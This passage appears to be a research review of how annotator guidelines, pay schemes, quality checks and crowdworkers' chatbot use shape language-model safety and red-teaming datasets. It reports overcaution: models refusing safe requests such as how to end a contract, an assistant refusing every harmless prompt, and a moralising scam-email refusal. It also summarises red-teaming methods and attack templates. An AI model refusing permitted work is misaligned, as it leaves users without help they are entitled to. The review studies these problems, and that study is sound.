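|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 34 / 61 | 23 / 49 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16 / 44 | 17 / 39 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26 / 63 | 21 / 59 |

Adding the red-teaming data made every model refuse many more unsafe requests, as intended, but also many more safe ones. The auditors identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies that counted as safe were failures to answer. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia answered after training on the helpfulness data alone, but apologised for not understanding the question after training on the full dataset. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's replies after full training, compared with 0.1% after helpfulness training. The auditors link this to the unhelpful replies marked as preferred in the data, which is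 convincing because the models' apologies are worded similarly.

Over-refusal also varied with the group mentioned. Some identity terms appear more often in the red-teaming prompts, so the model probably learned to use them as a shortcut for deciding when to refuse. After full training, GPT-2 refused 92% of safe prompts about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people, but 20% of those that used the word "older". Removing the conversations that contained identity terms, about 4% of the training set, lowered refusals for almost all the groups. Comparing this with a model trained after removing the same number of conversations at random would have made the cause clearer.

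These experiments show how the red-teaming data affects a model, but they can't isolate the effect of the choice rule, because the full dataset adds the rule, the undefined question, the weak early model and the attackers' prompts all at once. The models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters. In the original project, which used models with up to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were better at learning from both kinds of data together.

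Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset. Half of them mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which the auditors say researchers have come to treat as an unavoidable part of making models safe, whatever data a model learns from. The two goals do sometimes conflict, since a model that refuses to help with a break-in is less helpful to the person who asked. But a model that can't explain how to end a contract is less helpful without making anyone safer.

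AIKosh, India's government data portal, still lists the dataset as *Anthropic HH-RLHF*. The entry, updated in August 2026, describes the replies as labelled by which is "more helpful or more harmless". The training files match that description, but the red-teaming workers were asked to choose the more harmful reply.

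## How much the guidelines leave to the annotator

Anthropic's researchers left red-teamers to decide for themselves what "harmful" meant, rather than giving them a long definition with a ruling on every doubtful case. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that either approach can be right, but that designers should choose one deliberately. Descriptive guidelines encourage annotators to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed survey. Prescriptive guidelines require everyone to apply one view, whether or not they share it. Someone studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive guidelines, while a platform that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

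### Sixty people and 200 tweets

To show the difference between descriptive and prescriptive instructions, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 crowdworkers in the UK to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each tweet met "the criteria for hate speech", and had a link to detailed guidelines. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group with only a one-sentence definition.

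| Guidelines | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators in the descriptive group agreed 73.9% of the time. Their kappa of 0.20 implies that labelling at random, in the same proportions, would have produced about 67% agreement, so they did not do much better than chance.

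The control group had a definition to apply, but its members disagreed as much as the people giving their own opinions. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. A short definition apparently left people to apply their own views.

The effect is probably smaller in ordinary data, because the researchers used only tweets on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. High agreement doesn't mean the labels are right, since 20 people can apply a bad rule consistently.

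Both approaches are hard to do well. A representative survey needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per item, and differences of opinion are difficult to tell from mistakes. Prescriptive guidelines make disagreement easier to interpret, because it means that someone misapplied the rules or that the rules have a gap. They also let outsiders see the view behind the labels and object to it. But they take a lot of work to write, and no one can foresee every case. The Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages.

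Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of abusive language and found two that fit neither approach clearly. In one, annotators had 11 criteria, including whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag. This criterion is written as a rule but leaves each annotator to decide what is problematic. The resulting labels are neither a good survey of annotators' views nor a consistent application of one policy. Anthropic's red-teaming data, collected without a definition of harm, has a similar weakness.

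Even when guidelines are detailed, annotators seldom record which one they relied on for each item. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points this out and proposes that they do. A company that later changed one rule could then find the labels that depended on it.

### A hotline number and a model that refused everything

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give an example from OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. The instructions left gaps, and some annotators who ranked replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The researchers warn that vague instructions can also produce models that are overcautious or judgmental. They don't report how many annotators favoured the hotline replies or what a model learned from them, so the example illustrates the problem without measuring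 its effect.

In another failure the researchers describe, annotators who knew the company's policies sampled four replies to each safety prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. The researchers had written detailed scoring rules and asked for diverse replies, but they hadn't said how often the replies to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only about a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal among their replies. Because the data contained equal numbers of prompts to refuse outright and prompts to answer, highly rated refusals outnumbered low-rated ones by three to one.

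The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. The assistant trained with it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation set, even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 refusals.

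This could happen even if every rating was correct, because the gap was in the instructions about which replies to collect. A reviewer checking ratings one at a time could easily have missed it.

### Turning a policy into true-or-false statements

Mu and colleagues also developed a method that needs far fewer human labels. They started with a sample policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigned each kind of request one of three responses:

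- a hard refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the assistant can't help
- a soft refusal, which in self-harm cases acknowledges the user's feelings but declines to give methods
- compliance

Next, they broke the policy down into propositions, true-or-false statements about a reply such as "it contains a short apology" or "it criticises the user's values". Ranking rules specify which combinations of propositions are better. When a request calls for a hard refusal, a refusal with a brief apology ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a reply with disallowed content ranks lowest.

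A language model, called the grader, reads each reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. During reinforcement learning, the total reward is

R_total = R + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is a feature such as the grader's probability for one proposition, and wᵢ is the weight given to that feature.

Suppose the reward model scores a lecturing refusal at 1.2 and a plain one at 1.0. The grader assigns a probability of 0.9 that the lecturing refusal is judgmental and 0.05 that the plain one is. If the weight for being judgmental is −1, the totals are 0.3 for the lecturing refusal and 0.95 for the plain one, so the plain refusal now scores higher.

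To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four replies of known quality to each prompt. For each pair of replies with different ranks, the fitting procedure tries to minimise

max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

which reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. In the example the lead is only 0.65, so the procedure would favour a heavier penalty for lecturing. Researchers labelled just 518 replies by hand, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

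The researchers used small questions because language models answer them more accurately than they rate a reply against a whole policy. The grader still has to be capable, since the largest judged 94% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 44%. The researchers contrast their rules with the broad principles in Constitutional AI, which leave a model to decide what counts as harmful.

Members of the team then compared three assistants without knowing which had written each reply.

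| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines safety (S) and willingness to answer (U):

F1 = 2SU / (S + U)

It treats both as equally important, which is a policy choice. A company more worried about disallowed content could reasonably prefer the assistant trained on human safety data, despite its lower score.

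The assistant with no safety training also had a surprisingly high F1, and the gap between it and the rule-based assistant was small relative to the uncertainty. But on a separate set of unsafe prompts from real users, only 69% of its replies were free of disallowed content, compared with 96% for the rule-based assistant and nearly 100% for the one trained on human safety data.

The people who supplied the human safety data also had detailed guidelines, and had worked under similar ones for months, so the gap between 97.1 and 91.7 does not by itself show that precise instructions work better than vague ones. The two conditions differed in other ways too. A model did the judging instead of people, and its judgments went straight into the reward instead of passing through a reward model. The example replies used for fine-tuning came from software in one condition and from annotators in the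 other. People and software also sorted the prompts separately, and sometimes disagreed about which ones deserved an answer.

An additional test suggests that putting rules directly into the reward helps. When the researchers added rules to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusals fell by about 16 percentage points in a medium-sized assistant. But someone has to think of each rule, and nobody will write one about hotline numbers abroad, for example, until they notice the problem.

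### The same annotators with more guidance

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing vague guidelines with precise ones in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They had the same annotators choose between replies under three conditions, then trained a reward model on each set of choices. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0.

| What annotators had | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two replies | 0.4 |
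| Also a description of the task, the qualities wanted and a guideline for that item | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The researchers used a different subset of the data for each condition so that people wouldn't remember items. Before the experiment, reward models trained on those subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points. The added guidance came with a gain of 0.7 points, so the guidance itself may have made little or no difference. The larger gain from the full protocol is less likely to be explained by differences between the subsets, but the protocol combined extra rules with tools for checking facts and running code, so the rules may not account for all of it.

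The benchmarks also cover much more than safety. A search engine can help an annotator check whether a method of getting into someone's email would work, but it is less useful for deciding whether an assistant should explain that method to a worried parent.

### Whose priorities fill the gaps

When designers add detail to guidelines, they fill the gaps with their own choices, which can be inconsistent. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training labels for InstructGPT, they told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. But for the final evaluation, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

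"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, gives reasons for having annotators put helpfulness first when labeling training data. Training the model to refuse would have involved difficult design decisions, it might have started refusing innocent requests, and different applications carry different risks. But the paper describes the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One would expect this result if annotators put helpfulness first, although nobody trained a second version with the priorities reversed.

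The published evaluation instructions go into more detail about trade-offs. Annotators should usually prefer the more truthful or harmless reply. They can choose a much more helpful reply that is slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in high-stakes areas such as therapy or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should consider which reply they would rather get from "a customer assistant who is trying to help". This is a reasonable standard for a company selling a service, but it applies customer service norms to judgments about harm.

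The instructions also discourage hedging in some cases. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply should reject the premise rather than say "it's not totally clear". But the researchers also told annotators to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this made the model hedge when asked what happens if a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin. Annotators have to know when each instruction applies. All 19 who answered a survey said their instructions were clear, but annotators chose the same reply only about 73% of the time.

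*Llama 2* (2023) describes the template for safe replies that Meta gave its annotators. A reply should deal with any immediate danger, then explain the risks to the user, then offer further information if possible. When a prompt could lead to a problematic reply, annotators were to put harmlessness above being informative or helpful. Meta also selected annotators partly for agreement with its own team's preferences, so the people applying the guidelines were likely to share the team's outlook.

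One example shows the resulting style. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version of the model wrote one. After further safety training, the model declined, called such emails "unethical and potentially illegal", and explained why deceiving people is wrong. It also suggested legitimate ways to communicate and urged everyone to use email for "positive and beneficial purposes".

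This reply largely follows Meta's template. Under the rules that Mu and colleagues wrote for OpenAI's experiment, it would probably lose marks for being wordy and judgmental. Anthropic's researchers, who wanted the model to be a "hostage negotiator", might have liked the explanation but not the moralizing. Annotators within each company could agree almost perfectly, and the three companies would still end up with different styles of refusal. High agreement within one company is therefore poor evidence that users would want the same thing.

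Meta's researchers also used templates to produce replies without human writers. They put a template suited to the type of risk in front of each prompt, had the model answer, and then trained it on the original prompt and the new answer. These templates raised safety scores more than a general request to be responsible did. But the scores came from a reward model trained on choices made under Meta's own guidelines, so they partly measure conformity to those guidelines. When a reply was already good, the template sometimes made it vaguer and filled it with generic concerns, so the researchers kept the new reply only if it scored higher than the original.

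### Leaked rulings on edge cases

Companies rarely publish their full guidelines, but some have leaked. Futurism describes a document that Inc. magazine obtained from Surge AI, which hires contractors to help train chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude. The document was last updated in July 2024 and covers subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence.

Much of the account describes rulings on particular requests. A chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that gay people all want to push an agenda. It should answer "what's a good joke about gay people?", as long as the joke isn't insulting and doesn't put anyone at risk. It shouldn't explain how to break into an office building, but it may give a "general, high-level explanation of avoiding security and looking for unsecured entrances".

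The rulings on the office building show why detailed guidelines still require judgement. An annotator has to decide when an explanation stops being high-level, and two careful people could decide differently. The guidelines also bar a chatbot from encouraging anything "illegal", although laws vary between countries and many contractors live far from the users.

Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and purely for internal research, and that the examples were deliberately provocative so that models could learn what danger looks like. Its age doesn't necessarily conflict with the 2024 update, since a company can keep revising an old document. The document is better evidence of how such guidelines are written than of their effects, because if it was only for research, it doesn't show what any commercial chatbot learned.

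### From style rules to judgement

OpenAI has recently moved away from detailed rules in one area of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which announced an earlier version, described sections on a warm and empathetic conversational style and on formatting, down to the use of bullet points.

In October 2026, OpenAI dropped much of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The new version keeps firm safety boundaries and is organised around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions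 don't address.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec leaves more to the model, but not necessarily to annotators. If OpenAI still collects human comparisons, someone has to tell annotators what good judgement looks like, or let them decide and accept that their views will differ. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version and that it is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

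The change may also be smaller than it sounds, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases. Such examples would also be a problem in annotators' instructions, because if a sample request is malicious, illegal and dangerous, the verdict doesn't show which of those features was enough to justify a refusal.

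## How pay, targets and quality checks change what is written

Even detailed guidelines leave a writer several acceptable ways to do a task, and some pay better than others. Suppose a company pays $0.50 for each accepted red-teaming prompt. One writer thinks of a new situation each time, which takes her five minutes, so she writes 12 prompts an hour and earns $6. Another takes a sentence that reviewers have already accepted and changes a word or two, which takes him one minute, so he writes 60 an hour and earns $30.

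Rejecting some of his prompts wouldn't remove the advantage. Hourly earnings are

60 × price × share accepted / minutes per prompt

so if reviewers accept everything she writes, they would have to reject four out of five of his prompts before he earned as little as she does. That's unlikely, because each prompt looks fine on its own, and the repetition only shows when someone reads many of them together.

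On some platforms a rejection also lowers a worker's approval rating, and researchers often admit only people with ratings of at least 97% or 98%. This discourages careless work, but it may encourage workers to use templates, because repeating a sentence that has already been accepted is less risky than trying a new idea.

### Other ways to pay

| Payment | How a writer earns more | Likely effect on the data |
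|---|---|---|
| Per item | Work faster | Templates, short items, easy topics |
| Per hour | Work longer | Time for new ideas, but no reward for having them |
| Bonus for a result | Produce whatever triggers the bonus | More of that result, and less of everything else |
| Prize for the best work | Beat the other writers | Some unusual items, but little effort from people who expect to lose |

These are predictions from the incentives, not results from an experiment that compared the four schemes.

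An hourly wage pays slow and fast writers the same, so a writer doesn't lose money by stopping to think, as she would if paid per prompt. It also pays a writer who does very little, and if the company responds by setting a target, writers are again under pressure to rush. A target of 20 prompts an hour leaves three minutes for each, so a writer who needs five has to start reusing sentences.

Prizes have to be large to change much. If 100 writers have an equal chance of winning $200 for the month's most original prompt, the prize is worth $2 to each of them on average. For someone who earns $6 an hour, that pays for 20 minutes of extra thought a month.

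### Anthropic's red-team dataset

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 people in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Anthropic recruited 307 of these people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers.

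Workers were told to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and get it to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They received a short list of example topics, but were otherwise told to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per conversation and choose only subjects they could tolerate. They described their plans before starting and rated their success from 0 to 4 afterwards. They considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

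Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn $15 or more. Upwork freelancers got at least $20 an hour. The Mechanical Turk workers, about 95% of the total, had a reason to hurry because they were paid per set.

Some workers wrote their attacks from templates. One template was a request for an insult, with blanks for the kind of person and the first letter of the word, which a worker could fill in repeatedly without thinking about whether the attack was useful. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to Mechanical Turk's incentives, since workers there earn more by finishing more tasks. That is the obvious explanation, but the researchers don't report how many attacks came from templates or whether the freelancers paid by the hour on the other platform used fewer. The published data include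 each worker's platform, so someone could compare the two groups, although any difference may also reflect the kinds of people each platform attracts.

About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Anthropic's preference data was similarly concentrated. The researchers found that differences between workers didn't change their main results about which models were hardest to attack. They didn't test whether a few people's interests had shaped the range of topics.

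To see what the attacks were about, Anthropic had freelancers read 1,000 of the conversations and give each up to two of 20 topic tags.

| More common | Less common |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and injustice | Child abuse |
| Hate speech and offensive language | Self-harm |
| Violence and incitement | Sexual exploitation and human trafficking |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying | Terrorism and organised crime |
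| Bullying and harassment | Animal abuse |

Pay may explain part of this, because asking for an insult takes less thought than most other attacks. But the instructions also told people to avoid subjects they couldn't tolerate, which would make attacks about child abuse and self-harm rarer however workers were paid. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. "Other" was a common tag, so the list of 20 tags didn't cover everything workers tried.

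People who work in content moderation advised Anthropic's researchers to pay for time rather than set quotas, because quotas add stress to work that is already unpleasant. Anthropic followed this advice for the freelancers who reviewed the conversations, but not for the Mechanical Turk workers who wrote most of the attacks. Paying those workers for their time would probably have been good for the data too.

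### Paying writers to defeat a model

In adversarial data collection, writers see a model's answer to each item they write and usually earn a bonus when the answer is wrong. This should discourage templates, because the bonus goes only to items the model can't yet answer correctly. It also changes which items people write.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method by randomly assigning workers to three groups. Workers in every group earned $0.75 for reading the opening of a Wikipedia article and writing five questions about it. Two of the groups also tried to write questions that a language model, either BERT or ELECTRA, would get wrong. They earned another $0.15 for each question it missed, so they could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

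The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial questions. Training on adversarial questions usually helped with other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third model, scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher on three such tests after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones, and the difference was more than 10 points on six.

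The questions may explain why. The table compares questions from the ordinary group with two selections of questions from the people who wrote to fool BERT. The last column shows how many questions BERT answered exactly right on BioASQ, a biomedical test, after training on each set.

| Training questions | Begin with "when" | Begin with "who" | Score on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13% | 19% | 35% |
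| Written against BERT, chosen at random | 9% | 16% | 30% |
| Written against BERT, only those that fooled it | 4% | 14% | 24% |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so writers who wanted the bonus stopped asking about them. Even the randomly chosen questions differ from the ordinary ones, so trying to fool the model changed what people wrote whether or not they succeeded. The same groups were offered the bonus and saw the model's answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

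The skew also depended on the model. Eighteen of 100 randomly chosen questions written against BERT needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of 100 ordinary ones. There was no such increase among questions written against ELECTRA.

A rough formula shows why this happens. If a topic makes up a share q of writers' ideas, and the model fails on a fraction f of them, the topic's share of successful attacks is proportional to

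q × f

If writers produce privacy and fraud requests equally often, but the current assistant mishandles 5% of the privacy requests and 25% of the fraud requests, fraud will outnumber privacy five to one among the successful attacks. Writers who notice this will stop trying privacy, which will make the imbalance worse. If the company's next assistant is weak on privacy instead, the data will be of little help, and nothing in it will show why it contains so much fraud.

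### Many rounds instead of one

Retraining the model as the data come in might fix this, because writers have to look for new weaknesses once the old ones are gone. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tried this for 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers read one of ten passages and wrote sentences that either followed from it or didn't. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool one retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and other workers checked the labels.

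For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate on a test that experts had written about the same passages. After that, its accuracy levelled off, while models trained on adversarial data kept improving. By the end, the model trained on data from the retrained-model group was 84.4% accurate. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%.

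The adversarial sentences were more varied and contained fewer annotation artifacts. A model that saw the sentence without the passage guessed the label correctly 75% of the time in the ordinary data and 70% in the data from the retrained-model group. Bonuses can therefore reduce the traces that writers leave, but many remain.

Part of the advantage of adversarial data was specific to the model the writers had worked against. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, it scored 85.8% with the adversarial sentences and 83.1% with the ordinary ones. The adversarial sentences therefore reduced its errors by about 16%, compared with 26% for the original model. On two tests with other passages, the two kinds of training data produced similar results. Each adversarial item also cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

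These results can be reconciled with Kaushik and colleagues'. The long experiment showed a gain on the ten passages its writers had worked on repeatedly, while the single round showed a loss on material from elsewhere. A company that collects attacks over many rounds can expect better coverage of the harms its writers keep exploring, but has less reason to expect better behaviour on harms they never try.

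### Guessing what the checker wants

Companies also check annotators' work by comparing it with the designers' answers or with what most annotators chose. Both methods reward annotators for predicting the expected answer, which may differ from their own.

Suppose an annotator earns a bonus whenever she agrees with the majority of five others. She thinks a refusal with an explanation is better than a flat one, but she knows that about 60% of annotators prefer the flat one. If the others answer honestly, the majority will choose the flat refusal 68% of the time, so choosing it too more than doubles her chance of a bonus. Once everyone reasons this way, agreement is close to perfect and the preference of the other 40% no longer appears in the data.

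That does no harm if the annotators' job is to apply the designers' judgement to more examples. But if their choices are meant to show what people think, the check gives them a financial reason to hide their own views.

Checks of this kind can also be bad at catching careless work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse an annotator who judges a share η of the items carefully and picks at random on the rest. An expert labels some of the same items. The chance that they agree on a particular item is

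1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2)

where p is the probability that a careful annotator would choose the first reply, and pₑ is the same probability for the expert. If both are 0.95, a careful annotator agrees with the expert about 90% of the time, and a careless one 50%. If both are 0.6, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time, so the expert can hardly tell her from someone flipping a coin.

Liu and colleagues estimate that, for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per annotator to tell good work from bad with reasonable confidence. For an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, the company might as well have the expert do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its comparisons had a clear winner.

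They propose showing annotators some items twice and checking whether the answers match. The chance of a match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how much even a careful annotator's answers vary. With δ at 0.2, a careful annotator matches herself 90% of the time, even on items that divide people. This removes the pressure to agree with anyone else, but it rewards consistency of any kind. An annotator who always picks the shorter reply without reading either would pass every time. And δ may not be small in practice, as the contradictory ratings in PRISM suggest.

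Liu and colleagues also compare two ways of turning these checks into pay. A bonus contract pays a fixed extra sum to anyone who passes a threshold, and a linear contract pays a little more for each additional match. For each, they calculate how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could see the quality of the work directly. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

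- 1 / √(n log n) for the bonus
- 1 / n for linear pay

Checking 400 items instead of 100 cuts the shortfall to about 44% of its former size under the bonus and to 25% under linear pay. No other contract improves faster than the linear one. The bonus does worse because it mainly motivates people near the threshold. Someone who will pass easily, or who has no chance, gains little from taking more care.

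The proof holds the number of items fixed, so it doesn't account for the temptation to work faster, which is the main problem with paying per item. It also assumes that careless annotators choose at random, whereas real ones might guess what the checker wants. It is still a good argument for gradual bonuses over all-or-nothing ones.

### When the writer uses AI

Workers can finish a writing task faster with a chatbot than with any template. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise a medical abstract, which they expected to take about four minutes. A worker who writes the summary in that time earns $15 an hour, while one who pastes the task into a chatbot and finishes in 30 seconds earns $120 an hour.

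The researchers trained a classifier on older human summaries and ones they generated with ChatGPT. They estimated that workers had used AI for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries collected. Keystroke records supported this estimate, since the classifier flagged none of the five summaries that people had typed without pasting anything.

Discouraging writers from using AI can reduce its use. A few weeks later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave the same task to 720 people on Prolific, a platform for research participants. Estimated AI use was 28% with no restrictions and 16% when the researchers asked people not to use it and disabled copying and pasting. AI-assisted summaries were more alike than human ones, but they kept more of the important keywords. People who obeyed a direct request to avoid AI kept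 fewer keywords than other human writers, so the request may have made their summaries slightly worse.

More recent figures vary widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and found signs of AI use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They paid $1.25 on both, so pay can't explain the gap. It probably comes from differences in the people or norms on each platform. The researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, and each group had only about 50 people. On Prolific, they detected no AI use when they simply asked people to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste made the answers worse.

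The Mechanical Turk figure is already out of date. Amazon closed the marketplace to new customers in July 2026 and announced, without giving a specific reason, that it would shut down on 30 September, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Better evidence about pay may come from *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a trial registered by Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026). It randomly varies base pay and bonuses for about 3,000 people, whose tasks include summarising and labelling data.

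Buyers can't rely on a platform's promises. Prolific advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants" while participants were telling researchers that they routinely used AI, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). An identity check confirms who holds the account but can't show whether that person wrote the text. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-written responses. Most of the 44 had judged by writing style, which is unreliable, and just over half had thrown the responses out.

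None of these studies looked at safety data, but the likely effects there are worrying. If a writer copies a refusal from a chatbot, it reflects another company's policy on what to refuse and how much to lecture, but the buyer trains on it as an example of how people think an assistant should answer. If an annotator asks a chatbot which reply is less harmful and submits its answer, the buyer receives the chatbot's output labelled as a human preference.

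AI use may also make the instruction packet more influential. Veselovsky and colleagues noticed that workers often copied the task instructions, presumably to use as a prompt. If hundreds of writers paste the same instructions into the same few models, the company gets much less variety than it paid for, and comparing workers' outputs will no longer reveal much about what people think.

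## How instructions decide which harms adversarial writers find

Anthropic told red-teamers to "make the AI behave badly" and mostly let them choose what to attack. Other projects specify a risk, a group it might harm, or a use for the model. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and Jo (2026) recruited 20 people in South Korea who face prejudice because they went to less prestigious universities, and asked them to find harmful replies about graduates like themselves. An American crowdworker with an open instruction would probably never think of that stereotype. But someone who spends a whole session on it won't find other harms, such as dangerous medical advice.

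| Instruction | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open ("make the AI behave badly") | Familiar harms that are easy to produce, and a few surprises | Harms that take knowledge or effort to produce |
| Names a risk, such as invasion of privacy | Many variations on that risk | Other risks, and forms of this one that the name doesn't bring to mind |
| Names a target group | Prejudices that outsiders may not know | Other groups, and harms that have nothing to do with identity |
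| Names a use, such as medical advice | Failures that ordinary users might meet | Failures in other uses |

The argument for open instructions is that nobody can list every risk in advance, so writers should be free to look for ones the company didn't expect. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that this freedom didn't always produce variety. Some people with limited time kept returning to subjects where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Subject experts had more time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's dataset, whose writers also had a financial reason to hurry, so the effect of the open instructions is hard to separate from the effect of the pay.

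### Three short instructions

Better evidence that a sentence or two can change what people write about comes from ordinary conversations. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people to talk to language models and rate the replies. The contradictory ratings in PRISM don't affect what people chose to talk about. The researchers asked each person for two conversations of each type:

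- unguided: talk about anything
- values: talk about something important to you, which could relate to work, religion, family and relationships, politics or culture
- controversy: talk about something on which people in your community, culture or country would disagree

Software sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving 30% unsorted. Every topic except climate change was significantly linked to the type of conversation. Unguided conversations were more often about popular culture, recipes and travel. Conversations under the values instruction were more often about relationships, job searches and religion, and those under the controversy instruction were more often about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the Israel–Palestine conflict.

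The same people wrote under all three instructions, so differences between writers can't explain this. The topics linked to the values instruction closely match three of the suggestions in its wording, much as benchmark writers copied their examples. But the controversy instruction suggested no topics, and people still converged on a few famous disputes. The researchers collected the data in late 2023, weeks after the war in Gaza began, which probably explains why people chose one of those disputes. The same instruction might have produced a different list a year earlier.

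The instruction also affected which models people preferred. A small open model, zephyr-7b, ranked high in the controversy conversations but not in the unguided ones, while the opposite was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. A company could therefore pick a different model depending on which instruction its evaluators were given.

The topics people raised also depended on who they were. For example, after controlling for the type of conversation, Kirk and colleagues found that people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. PRISM's participants weren't trying to make the models fail, so these results don't show how much an instruction would redirect a red-teamer. But red-teamers would probably pay at least as much attention to their assigned subject.

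### Filling in a template

If people left to themselves converge on a few subjects, a company can assign subjects at random. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, did this at Google DeepMind. A program generated each instruction from a template with up to five parameters:

- a rule from the company's safety policy, which the writer had to get the model to break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
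- a use for the model, such as finding information or entertainment
- a topic, which the writer chose before starting
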